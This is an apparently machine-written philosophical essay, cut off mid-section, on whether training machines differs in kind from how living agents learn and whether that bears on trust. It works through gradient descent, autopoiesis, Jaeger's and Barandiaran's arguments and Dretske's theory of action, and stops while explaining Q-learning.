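# Does machine learning differ in kind from learning by living agents, and does the difference matter for trust?

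## The claim, and the terms it depends on

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, people write a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of writing out the rules for a task. A procedure then adjusts the parameters until the program does the task well. Spam filters, face recognition, Go-playing programs and the large language models behind chatbots are all made this way. People already used the word "learning" for themselves and for animals, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether it also fits what these programs do.

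Some philosophers and biologists claim that training a machine differs in kind from the learning of a living agent, and that this difference matters for trust. In their view, an animal or a child learns while it acts, picks much of what it learns from, and changes its own aims along the way, whereas a machine is trained to lower a score that somebody else defined. Relying on something, such as a bridge, means expecting it to perform and acting on that expectation. Trust is reliance on someone from whom one expects goodwill or commitment, and who can therefore betray that trust. Proponents argue that if a trained machine has no aims of its own, it has no goodwill to offer, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it. Someone could accept the difference in learning and still deny that trust depends on it, so each claim needs its own evidence.

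### How gradient descent works

Most current systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter a little in the direction that lowers a chosen error score. The simplest case is a model with one parameter, such as y = wx, where x is the input, y the output and w the parameter. Suppose the model is given one example, in which x is 2 and y should be 4. The correct value of w is 2. Gradient descent starts here from w = 0 and adjusts w using only the error score ½(wx − y)², which is half the squared difference between the model's output and the correct one.

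At w = 0 the model outputs 0, misses by 4 and scores an error of 8. The slope of the error, meaning how fast it changes as w changes, is (wx − y) times x, which comes to −4 × 2 = −8. A negative slope means that the error falls as w rises. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from w:

w = 0 − 0.1 × (−8) = 0.8

The model now outputs 1.6, the error has dropped to 2.88 and the slope is −4.8, so the next step takes w to 1.28. The following two steps take it to 1.568 and about 1.741. Each step removes two fifths of the remaining distance to 2, so w gets as close to 2 as we like but never reaches it. After ten steps, w is about 1.988. Training a large language model repeats this process with billions of parameters and a score for how badly the model predicted the next word.

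A person outside the process supplied the example, wrote the error score, picked the step size and decided when to stop. These choices affect the result. With a step size of 0.5, w would alternate between 0 and 4 forever. If the person had typed a target of 6 instead of the correct 4, w would have approached 3 just as smoothly, because nothing in the arithmetic distinguishes a correct target from a mistaken one.

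At full scale, whole teams make the same choices. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe an assembly line of engineers and data scientists who collect, format and curate the data, and design a separate loss function (another name for an error score) or reward for each component of a model. They write that learning in current AI is "*outsourced* to human experts".

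### Training, deployment and the varieties of learning

Training is the phase in which the procedure adjusts the parameters. Deployment is the phase in which people use the result, usually with the parameters fixed. If someone stops training the toy model after ten steps and enters x = 5, it returns about 9.94, and w stays at 1.988 whether or not that answer is good.

The toy case is an example of supervised learning, which is training on inputs paired with target outputs. Language models are first trained in a similar way, but each target is simply the next word in the text. People therefore don't have to label the data, though they still choose the texts and decide how to turn them into prediction tasks.

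In reinforcement learning, the system acts, and training uses the rewards that follow. Training usually aims to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one moment and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Unlike y = wx, a reinforcement learner produces much of its own data by acting. People normally still supply the reward function, although Dupoux and colleagues note that some systems generate rewards internally, for novelty or curiosity.

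In-context learning is harder to classify. A user puts a few examples of a task into a language model's input, and the model then does the task on a new case without any change to its parameters. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an outer loop, in which training adjusts parameters over a broad range of tasks, and an inner loop, which adapts only the model's internal representations during use. Researchers differ on how much the inner loop adds. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the examples activate relevant knowledge already held in the parameters. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, say that models can pick up patterns absent from their training. They also show that, for a standard building block of these models, processing an input with examples is mathematically equivalent to processing it without them after a small change to one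 layer's parameters. The stored parameters stay the same, and the effect disappears when the examples are removed, so in-context learning is a borderline case for any definition that requires a lasting change.

### Difference in kind, and five contrasts

A difference in kind is one that more data, larger models and longer training would not remove. Dupoux and colleagues argue for such a difference. Deployed models meet inputs unlike their training data, and they argue that a bigger training set cannot solve this because the world always contains unseen cases and keeps changing. They therefore propose building machines differently, with one component that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that switches between them. Their argument is about how people now train machines, so even if that training differs in kind from a child's learning, it doesn't follow that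 every possible machine must differ in kind from living things.

"Differs in kind" is also too broad to test as a single claim. It covers five contrasts, and evidence that bears on one may not bear on the others.

| Contrast | A child | The model y = wx |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | In part, the child | Whoever wrote the error score |
| Who chooses the data | In large part, the child, by looking, handling and asking | Whoever supplied the example |
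| Whether learning continues in use | Yes; there is no separate phase of use | No; w stays where training left it |
| Whether learning changes the learner's own aims and ways of learning | Yes | No; the score and the step size stay the same |
| Whether the learner's existence depends on it | In the long run, yes | No |

The child's column is less clear-cut than it looks, because a child doesn't choose all of its goals. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes organisms as learning actively and continuously, and as using their actions both to satisfy existing goals and to generate new ones. But the existing goals include keeping the body's internal state within bounds, and nobody chooses to be hungry. A living learner can plausibly build further goals on top of these.

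The equation y = wx also does not represent everything that people build. *Subjective functions* (2025) observes that the standard reinforcement learner pursues goals given to it, under a reward that does not depend on any feature of the learner. It then proposes an agent that selects its own goals using its expected prediction error, which does depend on the learner. A critic can reply that a person chose that quantity, so the designer still determines the goals indirectly. The reply has some force, though evolution played a rather similar role in shaping the child's curiosity.

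Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially *nothing*". Setting aside in-context learning, that is about right for a model with fixed parameters and no memory, but it does not fit every deployed system. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) covers systems that update their parameters, memory, tools and workflows in response to their own record of actions and the feedback on them. Since such systems exist, a fixed w is a design choice, though their existence does not establish how well they keep what they learned before.

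Changing one's behaviour is also different from changing how one learns. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes a system that adapts its behaviour within an episode from one that adapts the learning system itself, including its architecture and training settings. In the toy case, the first changes w and the second changes the 0.1. A system could change how it learns without changing its aims, so evidence about how it learns is not necessarily evidence about its aims.

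Engineers have done least to blur the contrast over existence, and the strongest versions of the claim depend on it. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that training only modifies weights (parameters) on hardware that neither builds nor feeds itself, so any goal the machine ends up with, even an unplanned one, is imposed on it. On this view, an organism's drive to survive comes from its self-production, the process of making and maintaining its own parts.

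### Whether machines learn at all

One can accept all five contrasts and still say that machines learn. Whether machines learn at all is a separate question from whether they learn as agents, and much of the dispute over the phrase "machine learning" comes from confusing the two.

In 2018, Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel denied outright that machines learn, using a standard taken from mathematics. In their example, as retold by the trade publication Information Age, a pupil comes home claiming to have learned the factorial function, n!, which multiplies together the whole numbers from 1 to n, and a parent checks with homework questions. Kodelja (2019) explains in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?* that, by the mathematical standard, an agent has really learned a function on the natural numbers only if it understands the function's formal definition,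 can produce the right value for every input, and can prove that those values are correct. Bringsjord and colleagues concluded that no existing form of machine learning met all three conditions.

The standard is coherent but strict. As Kodelja reports, the same group finds no real learning in conditioning or in learning by observation either. By that standard, a dog that has learned to sit and a toddler who has learned to copy a playmate haven't really learned, so it cannot support a claim that living learners differ from machines. The verdict also concerned the methods of 2018 and would need to be checked again for later ones, which people can do by testing whether a program can write a correct proof. Bringsjord and colleagues went further on creative writing. They said that one learns it by generating stories, taking in the reaction and generating again, and they found it hard to imagine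 this happening even in the machine learning of the future. Reinforcement learning follows that loop in outline, whatever the quality of the stories.

Kodelja traces the dispute to the word "real". Real learning may mean learning as opposed to something that only resembles it, or it may mean the highest form of human learning, with understanding and justified true belief. Machines can fall short of that highest form and still learn. He gives the example of a version of Arthur Samuel's 1950s checkers program that simply saved the board positions it met, along with their scores, and soon played good openings. If a child's rote learning counts as learning, it is hard to see why the program's does not.

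Margaryan's *Why Machine Learning Is a Misnomer* (2026) draws on the social sciences to deny that machine learning is learning. It compares algorithms with human learning as theories of social practice and social cognition describe it, finds a fundamental mismatch, and objects to using "uniquely human nomenclature" for mechanical processes. The mismatch is easy to believe, since y = wx does not take part in any social practice. The claim that the vocabulary is uniquely human is much more doubtful, because students of animal behaviour have written about learning in other species for over a century.

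Jacob Browning, a philosopher of AI at New York University, defends the opposite view in an essay written when the language model GPT-3 was new. He defines learning broadly, as improving at a given task over time, and argues that it needs no conscious agent, only many trials, some way of varying the response and some signal of better or worse fit. Evolution and much animal training work this way. His machine example is AlphaGo, which went through some 30 million trials before it played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that few people would have considered. Gradient descent is a little more directed than this account suggests, because the slope determines which way it moves. Browning says it would be "needlessly reductive" to call human learning the only real learning.

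Each of these writers is right by his or her own definition of learning. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a list of more than 50 definitions in psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. Some exclude machines by their wording alone. Burgos (2018), in *Is a Nervous System Necessary for Learning?*, found that definitions in terms of behaviour tend to mention only living organisms. Others are meant to include machines. Under Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, which Kodelja quotes, a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. De Houwer and Hughes, in *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups*, count as learning any change in how a system behaves towards a stimulus that results from regularities in its environment. Lövdén and colleagues object that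 a system may learn something without showing it. They propose instead that learning is the processing of information from the environment that changes a system's properties, and with them what it could do and how it reacts to that information. This definition rules out growth and ageing as such, and it avoids the word "experience", which they think suggests awareness.

The toy model passes all three of these inclusive tests. It also passes if learning is a lasting change in a system, caused by experience, that alters how the system responds later, provided that "experience" means only what the system has taken in. This broad sense is the useful one for comparing machines with animals because it does not decide the comparison in advance. But calling a system a learner in this sense implies very little about it. Mitchell's definition includes a measure of performance but does not specify who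 supplies it, so a system that wrote its own measure and one that received it from an engineer count equally as learners.

That slot raises the question of agency. An agent is a system that acts for goals, and accounts differ on whether the goals must be its own and what would make them so. Browning defends "learning without a learner" and does not claim that machines are agents, so someone who denies that they are can fully accept his view. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency, likewise grants that a designed system can learn, but adds that it normally does so within variables and goals that its designers established. "Normally" leaves room for exceptions, and anyone who holds that only living things learn as agents has to show that there can be none.

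## The argument that only living things learn as agents

The most sustained case for restricting agency to living things comes from biologists and philosophers who study how organisms keep themselves alive. They don't deny that machines learn. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, puts learning among the abilities that people can turn into a formal procedure, at least where the learner could state what it has learned. He denies that a program could learn for purposes of its own. Others reach the same view by similar steps, and the reasoning they share comes to this:

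1. An agent has goals of its own.
2. A system's goals are its own only if they arise from its need to keep itself in being.
3. Only a system that produces itself has that need.
4. Trained programs do not produce themselves.
5. Therefore trained programs have no goals of their own, and their learning serves the goals of someone else.

The conclusion goes slightly beyond the premises. If a program has no goals of its own, its learning might serve someone else's, but it might also serve nobody's, as when training leaves a program pursuing something that neither its designers nor its users wanted. Proponents rule out the second possibility by attributing every machine goal to a maker. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, hold that apparent agency in machines reflects the agency of the humans who created them. That is a further claim about whom to credit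 with a goal, and facts about how a machine works don't establish it.

The premise that trained programs do not produce themselves describes existing machines, and nobody seriously disputes it. The claim that only living things learn as agents depends on the preceding premise, that only self-producing systems need to keep themselves in existence. If engineers built a machine that produced itself, the argument would give no reason to deny it goals. But if the argument is sound, present methods would not produce agents just by using more data and larger models. Jaeger writes that agency "is not a matter of size or scale" but of organization.

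Computer scientists often call a system an agent even if it has no goals of its own. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, quote the standard textbook definition, by which an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This includes a thermostat. The philosopher Luciano Floridi likewise treats systems like GPT as agents, though without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, find such definitions too liberal because they miss the difference between doing something, such as reaching for a bicycle, and having it happen, such as stumbling towards the bicycle in a strong wind. People can still use the wider definition, but the claim about trust depends on whether machines have aims of their own, so it requires the narrower one.

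### How a cell comes to have a goal

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called self-production autopoiesis. Jaeger describes it in a living cell as three processes, each of which needs the other two. Metabolism turns nutrients into large molecules, including proteins and the fatty molecules of membranes. A new protein is a chain that must fold into a particular shape before it can do its job, and it folds reliably only in a fluid of the right composition. Transport across the cell's membrane maintains that fluid by bringing in nutrients and salts and removing waste. This requires a finished membrane with working transport proteins, which metabolism and folding produce. If any one of these processes stops for long, the others stop too.

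A cell spends energy building the structures that channel its energy. Its enzymes, for instance, steer the reactions that produce more enzymes. A candle flame keeps going by drawing in fuel and air, but it doesn't make its own wick. The cell therefore has to work to go on existing. Jaeger calls continued existence the primary goal of any organism and points out that nobody told the organism to pursue it.

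Other things acquire value from that goal. A bacterium in a sugar gradient swims in short straight runs broken by random turns. It turns less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so on balance it drifts towards the sugar. Barandiaran and Almendros treat this as the model case of agency. The bacterium's metabolism determines which chemicals are good for it, as nutrients, and which are bad, as poisons that damage its membrane. Its food-seeking can therefore succeed or fail by a standard that its own body supplies. If a chemical fits its sugar receptors but yields no energy, the bacterium swims towards it and starves, and this is a failure even without an observer to judge it.

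The argument about goals does not require the bacterium to think or feel. Bekkers and Ciaunica, in their paper on unplugging a seemingly sentient machine, claim that consciousness requires self-producing life, but the argument about goals does not depend on this.

The toy model y = wx has no standard of this sort. If somebody trains it on a mistaken target, only that person has reason to object. Soto and Sonnenschein ask who would evaluate the success of an AI's actions, the supposed agent or its creator. Jaeger made the point more generally in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026). He said that nothing is good or bad for a thing unless it has to work to stay in existence, so a computer cannot judge and can only apply values that came from outside.

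The bacterium responds to whatever its receptors register, which may not be what feeds it, much as a training score may not measure what people wanted. When its receptors mislead it, the bacterium fails by its own standard and cannot notice. It may well illustrate having a goal of one's own, but its preference for sugar is inherited, so the example does not yet illustrate learning.

One can also doubt that only self-producing systems have something to lose. Falling apart is not enough. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, mention whirlpools and soufflés, which deteriorate without being alive, and argue that the prospect of destruction matters only to something whose organization works against it. A telephone does not meet this condition. Its owner can program it to give increasingly urgent warnings as the battery runs down, but if the battery dies, the telephone will work just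 as well once recharged. Jaeger likewise observes that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm indefinitely without affecting its performance.

Stopping and restarting can't be the whole difference, though. Clinics freeze human embryos for years and then thaw them, and some bacteria survive bad conditions as dormant spores, yet nobody infers that they have nothing at stake. Unlike living things, the telephone doesn't maintain itself while it runs. Researchers have begun to build agents that must obtain the resources for their own upkeep. These are a harder case, because they have something to lose but still don't produce themselves.

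### Body, code and world

Self-production is one of three differences Jaeger finds between organisms and algorithms. Another is that an organism does not separate its body from its code. Engineers separate hardware from software so that one machine can run any program. In a cell, DNA encodes the enzymes that read it. Its instructions are also incomplete, because no gene specifies the final folding of a protein, which depends on physics and on the state of the whole cell. A program plays no comparable part in making the computer it runs on. Jaeger thinks a robot body would not change this, because engineers would still supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the software.

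Jaeger concedes that a program could, at some level, produce itself inside a simulation. People have long known how to generate self-producing patterns on grids of simulated cells, and have devised formal systems whose operations can redefine the rules of the program. But he doubts that such a simulation would amount to life, partly because of a mathematical argument by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that every simulation of an organism must leave something out. He also objects that the simulated organism would not generate its own hardware.

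A simulated organism wouldn't make the computer it runs on. But a bacterium doesn't make its sugar or water either, and one could count the computer as part of the simulated organism's surroundings instead of its body. The answer then depends on where the system ends and its environment begins, which is hard to say for software. Barandiaran and Almendros face this problem with language models, where the system might be the input as it passes through, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware that runs them.

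Jaeger's remaining difference is between large and small worlds, terms he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as a game of chess, someone has defined every variable and every possible problem. In a large world, information is scarce, often ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and a creature has to identify its problem before it can solve it. Even a bacterium does this in a modest way when it tells nutrients from toxins. Jaeger argues that algorithms never have to identify their own problem, because someone has turned the world into data for them and set a target.

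From this Jaeger drew conclusions about ability that have held up poorly. He wrote in 2023 that programs could not deal with ambiguity or use common sense, and that a purely syntactic construct contains no double meanings. Yet Barandiaran and Almendros, who share his doubts about machine agency, report that language models can explain jokes, with notable limitations, and that researchers have declared the Winograd schema challenge obsolete. That test requires a program to use common sense to decide what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Models trained on enough text evidently learn a good deal about what is relevant to people. Jaeger can still say that the models' standards of relevance are borrowed from the people who wrote the text, but that is no longer an argument about what the models can do.

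### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether a language model is an agent, using three conditions that Barandiaran and other colleagues proposed in 2009. An agent must make or at least sustain itself as a distinct thing (individuality). It must act by norms that come from what it needs to survive (normativity). And it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings (interactional asymmetry). A hospital patient in a nurse's care meets the first two conditions, and the care serves his own needs, but he fails the third because he is not the one acting.

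| Condition | A bacterium on a sugar gradient | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Its metabolism makes its parts and the membrane around them | Fails: people build and maintain it, and its own activity does not even affect it |
| Normativity | Its make-up settles which chemicals are good or bad for it | Fails: engineers supply the error score, and the model runs no risk if it does badly |
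| Interactional asymmetry | It steers itself along the gradient and takes in sugar | Partly fails: it reacts to prompts, though its own output becomes new input |

The verdict on asymmetry is only partial because of how people now use these models. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Developers also add memory, planning and tools, so one instruction can set off a long chain of steps. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions give the model more of the initiative. They still deny that it acts, because they think an action requires a norm of the actor's own.

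Models fail the individuality condition partly because of how they are designed. The claim that a model's activity does not affect it is not true of systems that update their parameters or memory during use, although these systems are still far from making themselves.

The evidence on normativity is mixed. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that models can often find errors in their earlier answers when asked to look, but never realize a mistake without a prompt. This argument is weaker now that developers have built planning and self-evaluation into so-called reasoning models, a change the same paper describes. The point about the error score is stronger, because the score comes from outside the model however thoroughly the model checks its own work.

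This argument presupposes a theory that ties mind to the living body. As Barandiaran and Almendros say, a rival tradition takes thinking to consist of drawing inferences from representations of the world, and by that standard language models easily count as agents. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, who starts from reinforcement learning, does not require metabolism for minimal agency either. The three conditions convincingly distinguish a language model from a bacterium, but they count against the model's being an agent only if one already accepts that a system's own goals come from its self-production.

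### Evolution and the origin of goals

Natural selection gave bacteria the tendency to swim towards sugar, because ancestors that did so left more descendants than those that did not. Gradient descent shapes a program's parameters in a comparable way. If a bacterium's goals are its own even though an outside process produced them, it is hard to see why a trained program's goals can't be its own too.

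Soto and Sonnenschein see this way of thinking as a legacy of twentieth-century biology. They quote the philosopher Lenny Moss, who described how theorists took the power to adapt out of the organism and moved it to an external force, natural selection, which Daniel Dennett called an algorithm. Soto and Sonnenschein want to put agency back into the organism. But even if cells are active, as they argue, natural selection may still have shaped what that activity is directed toward.

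Jaeger's account offers a better reply. He accepts that well-adapted behaviour often results from natural selection, but he places the goal of staying alive in how a cell works now. If chemists assembled a bacterium from scratch, it would have no ancestors but would still die without food. Soto and Sonnenschein can't easily use this reply, because they count descent from earlier organisms as part of what makes something an organism. A defender could add that natural selection has no purposes, whereas the person who writes an error score does, so an organism's goals don't belong to anybody else.

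The reply succeeds, but anyone who gives it has to drop the idea that a goal is one's own only if nothing outside put it there. The point about purposes doesn't save that idea, because a goal can come from other people's purposes and still belong to the animal that has it. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd over many generations, for their own purposes, and a good sheepdog's eagerness to herd is still the dog's. The argument therefore can't rest on who sets the goal, which is one of the five contrasts between a child and a trained model. It has to rest mainly on another of the five, whether the learner's existence depends on its learning.

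### Goals other than survival

Living things have many goals that their own survival doesn't explain, and a few that prevent it. Jaeger acknowledges that some organisms sacrifice themselves, and he explains most cases by the benefit to offspring, relatives or others of their kind. Human suicide is an exception, and he says that overcoming the survival instinct takes considerable effort. He may be right, but a parent that dies for its young is not preserving itself, and it would be odd to say that the goal is therefore not its own.

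Other proponents loosen the premise. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that mental life can be a source of norms, just as metabolism can. They see a person as a network of habits sustained by use, and think much of what people do serves to preserve that identity. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to get a passage about GPT right because he thinks of himself as a philosopher. Beaulieu and Kriegman similarly allow, in a footnote, that an objective might serve to preserve an identity or a commitment instead of a body. They require only that whatever is preserved can fall apart and resists doing so.

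If habits and commitments count, metabolism is no longer obviously necessary. A program could in principle have a set of dispositions that reinforce one another through use and that a change in its parameters could break up. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that human habits depend on a living body. They do, as do many other things, such as a person's taste in music, but this dependence doesn't show that the body makes them the person's own.

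Defenders can also say that survival came first and that every other goal grew out of it. This is a plausible history of how living things came to have goals, but it leaves open whether there is another way to get them. Nobody has shown that a program has a self-sustaining identity of the required kind, and "dispositions that reinforce one another" is loose enough that almost any software with feedback might qualify, so those who want to include machines need a stricter definition. But if defenders hold that only survival can make a goal one's own, they must deny that many ordinary human goals are people's own. If they accept other sources, the argument no longer excludes machines.

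### Uses that nobody can list

Roli and colleagues use ordinary objects to argue that there is a limit to what programs can do. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts. New uses depend on what someone wants and what else is at hand, so nobody can list them all in advance. Nobody can deduce one use from another either, since the fact that an engine block can hold down paper doesn't imply that it can crack coconuts.

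They argue that an algorithm works by deduction from categories that somebody defined in advance. It can combine these categories in an enormous number of ways but cannot add to them. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts using only an engine block. It could work out how if its program already included the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. Without that information, it might bump into the block by chance, but it could not tell that "hard and sharp" was a useful discovery and "moves to the left" was not, because nothing measurably improves until the coconut cracks. They conclude that organisms, unlike programs, can exploit new uses for objects.

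A program might find a new use for an object even if nobody can list all the uses beforehand. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible states, a number with more than 3,000 digits. One sentence can define that set, though nobody could ever list it, and it contains a rough sketch of practically every object that people will ever invent. Fixing the number of dots does not fix what the pictures can mean. Similarly, a program that represents objects by their shape, weight and hardness can try out a use that its programmers never thought of.

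The robot's difficulty is real, because reinforcement learners often search for a very long time when the only reward comes at the end of many steps. But a slow search can still succeed, and the crows and chimpanzees that Roli and colleagues admire for improvising with tools also have to search.

Roli and colleagues anticipate some of this. They agree that deep learning finds patterns that nobody specified, but say that the data and the training set-up implicitly fix its categories and that designers still supply the function it maximizes. They also agree that programs surprise people, but say this is only because people can't follow such long calculations. Who supplies the function is irrelevant here, because the robot in their example has the goal of opening coconuts from the start, and the question was whether it could find the means. In the end they base the limit on the claim that algorithms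 "cannot want anything". The argument from uses therefore depends on the argument from self-production and can't separately support it.

Their 2022 claim that programs cannot discover new uses can be tested, but the test would need unfamiliar objects and tasks. Asking a current language model what to do with an engine block would prove little, because its training data may contain their paper, including the coconut example.

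Jaeger made a similar argument about neurons in his Brain Inspired interview. He said that what a neuron contributes depends on its context and history, so nobody can list all its functions or be sure that an artificial replacement performs them all. He presented this as a point about models, which always leave something out. As a point about models, it is a sensible warning to anyone who hopes to replace a brain piece by piece. But it reveals little about what machines can do, because a machine can also do things its makers failed to list.

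Roli and colleagues raise another objection to their own account, which they call quite serious. There may be no experiment that can distinguish true agency from a sophisticated imitation. They give the example of a dot of red light in a San Francisco museum that seems to dodge visitors' hands, although simple feedback controls it. They answer that their account explains more than its rivals, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested these basic abilities in a laboratory. Explaining self-repair is a merit in a theory of life, but it does not settle whether something that never repairs itself could have goals.

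### What a program may change

A further argument is that even a program that modifies itself follows some rule it cannot change. Suppose someone gives the toy model a rule that shrinks its step size of 0.1 whenever w starts to jump back and forth. The program now changes how it learns, but the new rule stays as its author wrote it. A second rule could revise the first, but then the second would be fixed. As Beaulieu and Kriegman put it, "what the algorithm is permitted to alter is not itself open to modification." Living things acquire senses that nobody specified, but an image classifier, they say, will not become sensitive to temperature unless somebody designs it to be, even if that would help it classify images.

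But organisms also run on laws they cannot change. No cell can revise the chemistry that makes its own changes possible. Beaulieu and Kriegman themselves deny that organisms are infinitely plastic, and they hold that life requires constraints beyond those of physics. An unchangeable bottom level therefore can't distinguish machines from organisms, and it need not restrict a machine very much. As Jaeger explains, a modern computer keeps its program in the same memory as its data. A program can therefore overwrite its own instructions, as some do, while the fixed hardware can still run any program that fits in its memory.

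Beaulieu and Kriegman can reply that an engineer's design for a classifier determines that its inputs are pictures and its outputs are labels, whereas the laws of chemistry don't determine what counts as an input for a bacterium. This is a fair description of most machines, but it is too strict as a test of agency, because an individual person would fail it too. Someone who needs to detect carbon monoxide buys an alarm rather than growing a new organ. Growing animals build their own eyes and ears, but only of kinds that their species already has. New senses arise over many generations, so the comparison is between a single trained model and a whole line of descent.

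Beaulieu and Kriegman also describe a machine that did acquire a sense. Around 1960 the cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal circuits in a solution by electrochemical deposition, under the control of automata that competed for energy. He supplied energy only to automata whose circuits showed some response to sound, and the circuits developed a sensitivity to vibration that nobody had designed. Although Pask chose the goal, Beaulieu and Kriegman take the experiment as a model for building machines that help design themselves.

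Jaeger also allows that a machine could have a standard of its own. The host of Brain Inspired suggested that Jaeger wasn't opposed to the idea of someone building a device with judgement but thought it was very far off, and Jaeger replied "absolutely". He said such a device would need hardware that maintains, configures and manufactures itself, which nobody was actively pursuing. *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care*, The Transmitter's short notice for the same interview, makes a more sweeping claim. It says that living beings must continuously regenerate themselves and judge what is important, and that AI "does not and cannot". In the interview, Jaeger applied the "cannot" to the way people build computers now. By his standard, a manufactured thing with a radically different design could have goals of its own, whether or not biologists called it alive.

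## The argument that training can make an agent

The biological argument starts from what an organism does to stay alive. Other philosophers start from how a system came to behave as it does. They don't require metabolism or self-production, so in their view a machine with the right kind of training could be an agent. They draw heavily on the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who was trying to work out how people's beliefs help explain their actions. When someone raises an arm to switch on a computer, nerves and muscles seem to explain the movement completely, which leaves little for the person's beliefs to explain.

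### How a state gains control through its meaning

Dretske's solution depends on distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he illustrates the distinction with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes because they are why moving the mouse moves the cursor. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses a thermostat. A drop in temperature triggers the heater rather than the washing machine because somebody wired the thermostat that way. Dretske held that biological events trigger our movements, and that beliefs help explain why those events produce the movements they do.

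Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a bird whose visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores. Because the pellets taste good, it forms a connection between the visual state and pecking. If the state had occurred in front of gravel instead, pecking would have brought no reward and the connection would not have formed. So what the state indicates is part of why it now makes the bird peck. For Dretske, the state has in this way acquired the function of indicating red pellets, and it can fail at this, as when the bird mistakenly pecks at a red bead.

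Butlin condenses the theory into three conditions for a piece of behaviour to count as an action:

1. An internal state of the system occurs together with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state occurs together with that feature.

The learning requirement excludes many systems that might otherwise count as agents. The scarlet gilia, a wild flower that Dretske used as an example, changes the colour of its blossoms at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must keep track of the season and cause the change, but the plant did not learn to do this, so the change is not an action. The thermostat is excluded for the same reason. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should count when evolution and design can set up the same connections. Butlin admits that it is unsatisfying to answer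 that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents. He adds that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into making it, and then grants Dretske the learning requirement. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial? (1993)* raises the same doubt as Dennett by suggesting that engineers could load a machine in advance with states that are bound to acquire the right meanings later.

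Dretske did not think machines could qualify under his theory. According to Butlin, he wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial comes from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* discusses learning in early neural networks. Dretske's claim is also hard to defend, because an engineer who builds a learning procedure does not also build what the procedure learns.

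Ludwig's objections are more troublesome. He imagines a person who has existed for only five minutes. If this person opened a window, we would explain it by his wish for fresh air, although he has no history of learning that could have given the wish control over his arm. Butlin accepts the awkward consequence that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Anyone who ties agency to history has to say something like this, even though the replica would behave exactly as the adult does.

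On Dretske's account, a state gets its meaning by taking control of some behaviour. Another of Ludwig's objections is that this meaning comes too late to explain why the state took control, so the explanation must lie in the earlier correlation. Ludwig also points out that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. If I believe you have insulted me, I may insult you back, hit you or do nothing, depending on my temper and what else I believe and want.

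These are serious problems for a theory of human belief, and the last shows how much a person differs from a bird that pecks at pellets. But the case for machine agency needs only the idea that learned behaviour has a different status from behaviour that somebody built in, and the problems are less serious for that idea.

### Sensitivity to what comes later

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that was trained by supervised learning to sort images into 1,000 categories. During training, the network develops a pattern of activity that occurs when the image shows a panda. Because the pattern occurs with pandas, gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that the pattern produces the label "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions. But like a heart, which nobody thinks is an agent, it performs a function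 and doesn't seem to pursue anything.

Reinforcement learning also meets the three conditions, and Butlin argues that it adds something AlexNet lacks. In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, the system's outputs affect which input comes next, so the system has to learn which outputs lead to situations where it can get more reward.

Suppose a program plays a game that starts with a choice between action A and action B. A earns 1 point and ends the game. B earns 0 but leads to a second room, where the only available action, C, earns 10. A training method that uses only the immediate score will rate A at 1 and B at 0, so the program will pick A every time and never earn the 10 points.

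Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning that can find the better choice. It was part of DQN, a system that reached human-level scores on Atari video games in 2015. The program keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every action it moves the estimate towards what it has just found out, using this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

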